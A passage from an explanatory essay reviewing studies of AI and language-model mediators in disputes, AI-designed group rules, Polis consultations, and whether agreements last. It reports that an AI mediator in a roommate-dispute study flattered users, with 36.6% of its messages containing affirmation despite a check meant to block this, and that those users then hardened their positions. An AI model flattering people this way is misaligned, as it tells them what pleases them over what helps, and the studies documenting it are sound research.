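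Free riders still earned more than cooperative players under the AI planner, so higher earnings don't explain why players started cooperating. The researchers suggest that players may have wanted to be fair or to conform. That is encouraging for using a language model that has no power over anyone's money, although this planner changed who met whom, not what people had agreed.

### Rewarding what people do

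The games show that a developer can train an AI on what people do as well as on what they approve of, and that these targets can lead to different choices. A developer choosing by vote would have picked the formula for sharing the pool, but one choosing by total earnings would have picked the retrained AI. Total earnings are not a neutral target either, because they do not show who receives the money.

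A mediator for Maya and Tom could in principle be rewarded three months later, if Tom was still paying £28 and Maya had left the thermostat alone. Each quarrel would then produce one training signal per quarter. The game researchers avoided this delay by training on simulated players, who behaved very much like real people in the pool game. But a player in that game only chooses how much to return, while a simulation of Tom would have to predict whether he pays in a month when Maya has eaten his food.

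Rules that control payments also enforce themselves, while a group statement cannot exclude a free rider. A statement may not need that power if people deal with each other repeatedly. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of research on AI-designed rules, explains that repeated dealings often have several stable outcomes, including one in which everyone limits what they take and one in which everyone takes too much. An agreed text could help a group settle on the better outcome if each member expects the others to follow it. This applies to Maya and Tom, because either can stop cooperating if the other does. A driver passing through the town has much less reason to follow a text its residents signed.

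### Disputes in which either side can walk away

Research on language models in disputes comes closer to the flatmates' problem. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 Americans play an online seller whose customer says that the wrong basketball jersey arrived. The customer wants a refund, and each side has posted a bad review of the other. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each issue mattered to them. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 depending on the deal, but got no bonus if either side walked away.

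The points show why a mediator might help. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the bad review removed. The customer gave 57 to the refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed and 14 to keeping their own. A full refund with both reviews removed is worth 73 points to the customer and 30 to the seller, or 103 in all. No refund with both reviews left up is worth 14 to the customer and 55 to the seller, or 69 in all. The first deal is worth more in total, but an average seller would need something extra to prefer it.

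Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had an AI mediator. Both the human and AI mediators could see the two sides' priorities. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 whether the AI mediator should step in, and GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above 7.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
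| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). About half the disputes failed in every condition, even though the seller lost the whole bonus if the talks failed. In one failed dispute, a human mediator got both sides to consider the main term, a full refund in return for the jersey, but the talks still collapsed in an argument over reviews and an apology.

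The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed more, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce more total value than those mediated by a human, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

Hale and Gratch also found that negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after the AI spoke, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not fall reliably after a human mediator spoke. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human judgements moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness or fear, which the measure also included. Calmer messages are also a weak sign of progress if people may be just as likely to walk away.

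The largest limitation is that GPT-4o always played the customer, so the experiment tested whether a person would settle with a machine. The seller also had no real jersey, reputation or relationship to lose.

### Preparing one side with a professional as the comparison

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI with professional mediators, but only in the preparation before a negotiation. In a scenario like Maya and Tom's flat, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI and 18 to a human mediator, each for eight to ten minutes.

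The AI used separate parts, all built on GPT-4o, to predict the student's priorities and mood, write replies, and reject any reply that only offered approval or accepted a vague answer. Students' trust in the mediator rose about as much with the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47 on a 5-point scale) as with a human (from 3.09 to 3.73), and so did their confidence in a good outcome for everyone. The AI's predictions of what students wanted were more accurate, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

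Although part of the system checked the AI's replies, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36), which would give them more to trade in a negotiation. The sample was small, but the contrast fits the evidence that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a quarrel.

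In a second study, the researchers told the AI to validate less and to ask questions such as how a roommate might see things differently, which cut the affirmation rate to 16.8%. However, the other two roommates were fictional, and no negotiation followed. Bergen and Kraus measured how ready people felt, and neither kind of mediator reliably made them feel better prepared to understand the other side.

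### When a government acts on the result

Public consultations have consequences, but residents mostly give advice and leave the action to officials. Some consultations use Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that such platforms work for large numbers of people but may not capture the reasons for their votes.

In 2015, Taiwan used Polis, without a language model, to consult the public about Uber. The government later adopted rules that brought app-based taxis into its licensing system. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for the area's future. Jigsaw's software used Google's Gemini models to organise and summarise the results for local leaders, who were drawing up a long-term plan.

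The Taiwanese case shows that a government can turn areas of agreement into law. It does not show that taking part made anyone more cooperative, since a licensing rule also binds drivers who never voted. A single case also cannot show what the government would have done without the consultation. In Bowling Green, the model summarised people's priorities, which is much easier than getting residents to accept the costs of a particular project.

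### After the agreement

A change in behaviour can fade within one session. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave people sharing a resource a default amount to take. A low default reduced how much they took at first, but they soon behaved like people who had no default. By contrast, when groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from the first to the third under the AI manager of the common pool, and fell under the rule that divided the pool according to past returns. But the manager was still making decisions in every round, while a mediator usually leaves once people have agreed.

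Neither study of language models in disputes followed people afterwards, so neither can show whether an agreement would have lasted. A researcher could check whether Maya and Tom kept to theirs without relying on their opinions of each other, since Tom's payments leave a bank record and many thermostats log changes. The researcher would have to follow them for several months, because the first cold spell or a new partner could make the terms harder to keep than they were in the first week.

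The other missing comparison is with skilled human mediators. Hale and Gratch used novices, and the professionals in the roommate study never reached a negotiation. An experienced mediator might reach fewer agreements than an AI but better ones, for example by asking Tom what he will do in a month when he is short of money. If an AI settled 60 of 100 disputes and people kept 70% of those agreements, 42 would hold. If a professional settled only 50 but people kept 90%, 45 would hold. A study that measured only the number of agreements reached would favour the AI, and one that measured only the share kept would leave out the disputes that were never settled. Researchers would need to follow all 100 disputes in each condition and record what each person gave up in the agreements that held, since some may last only because one person keeps giving way.
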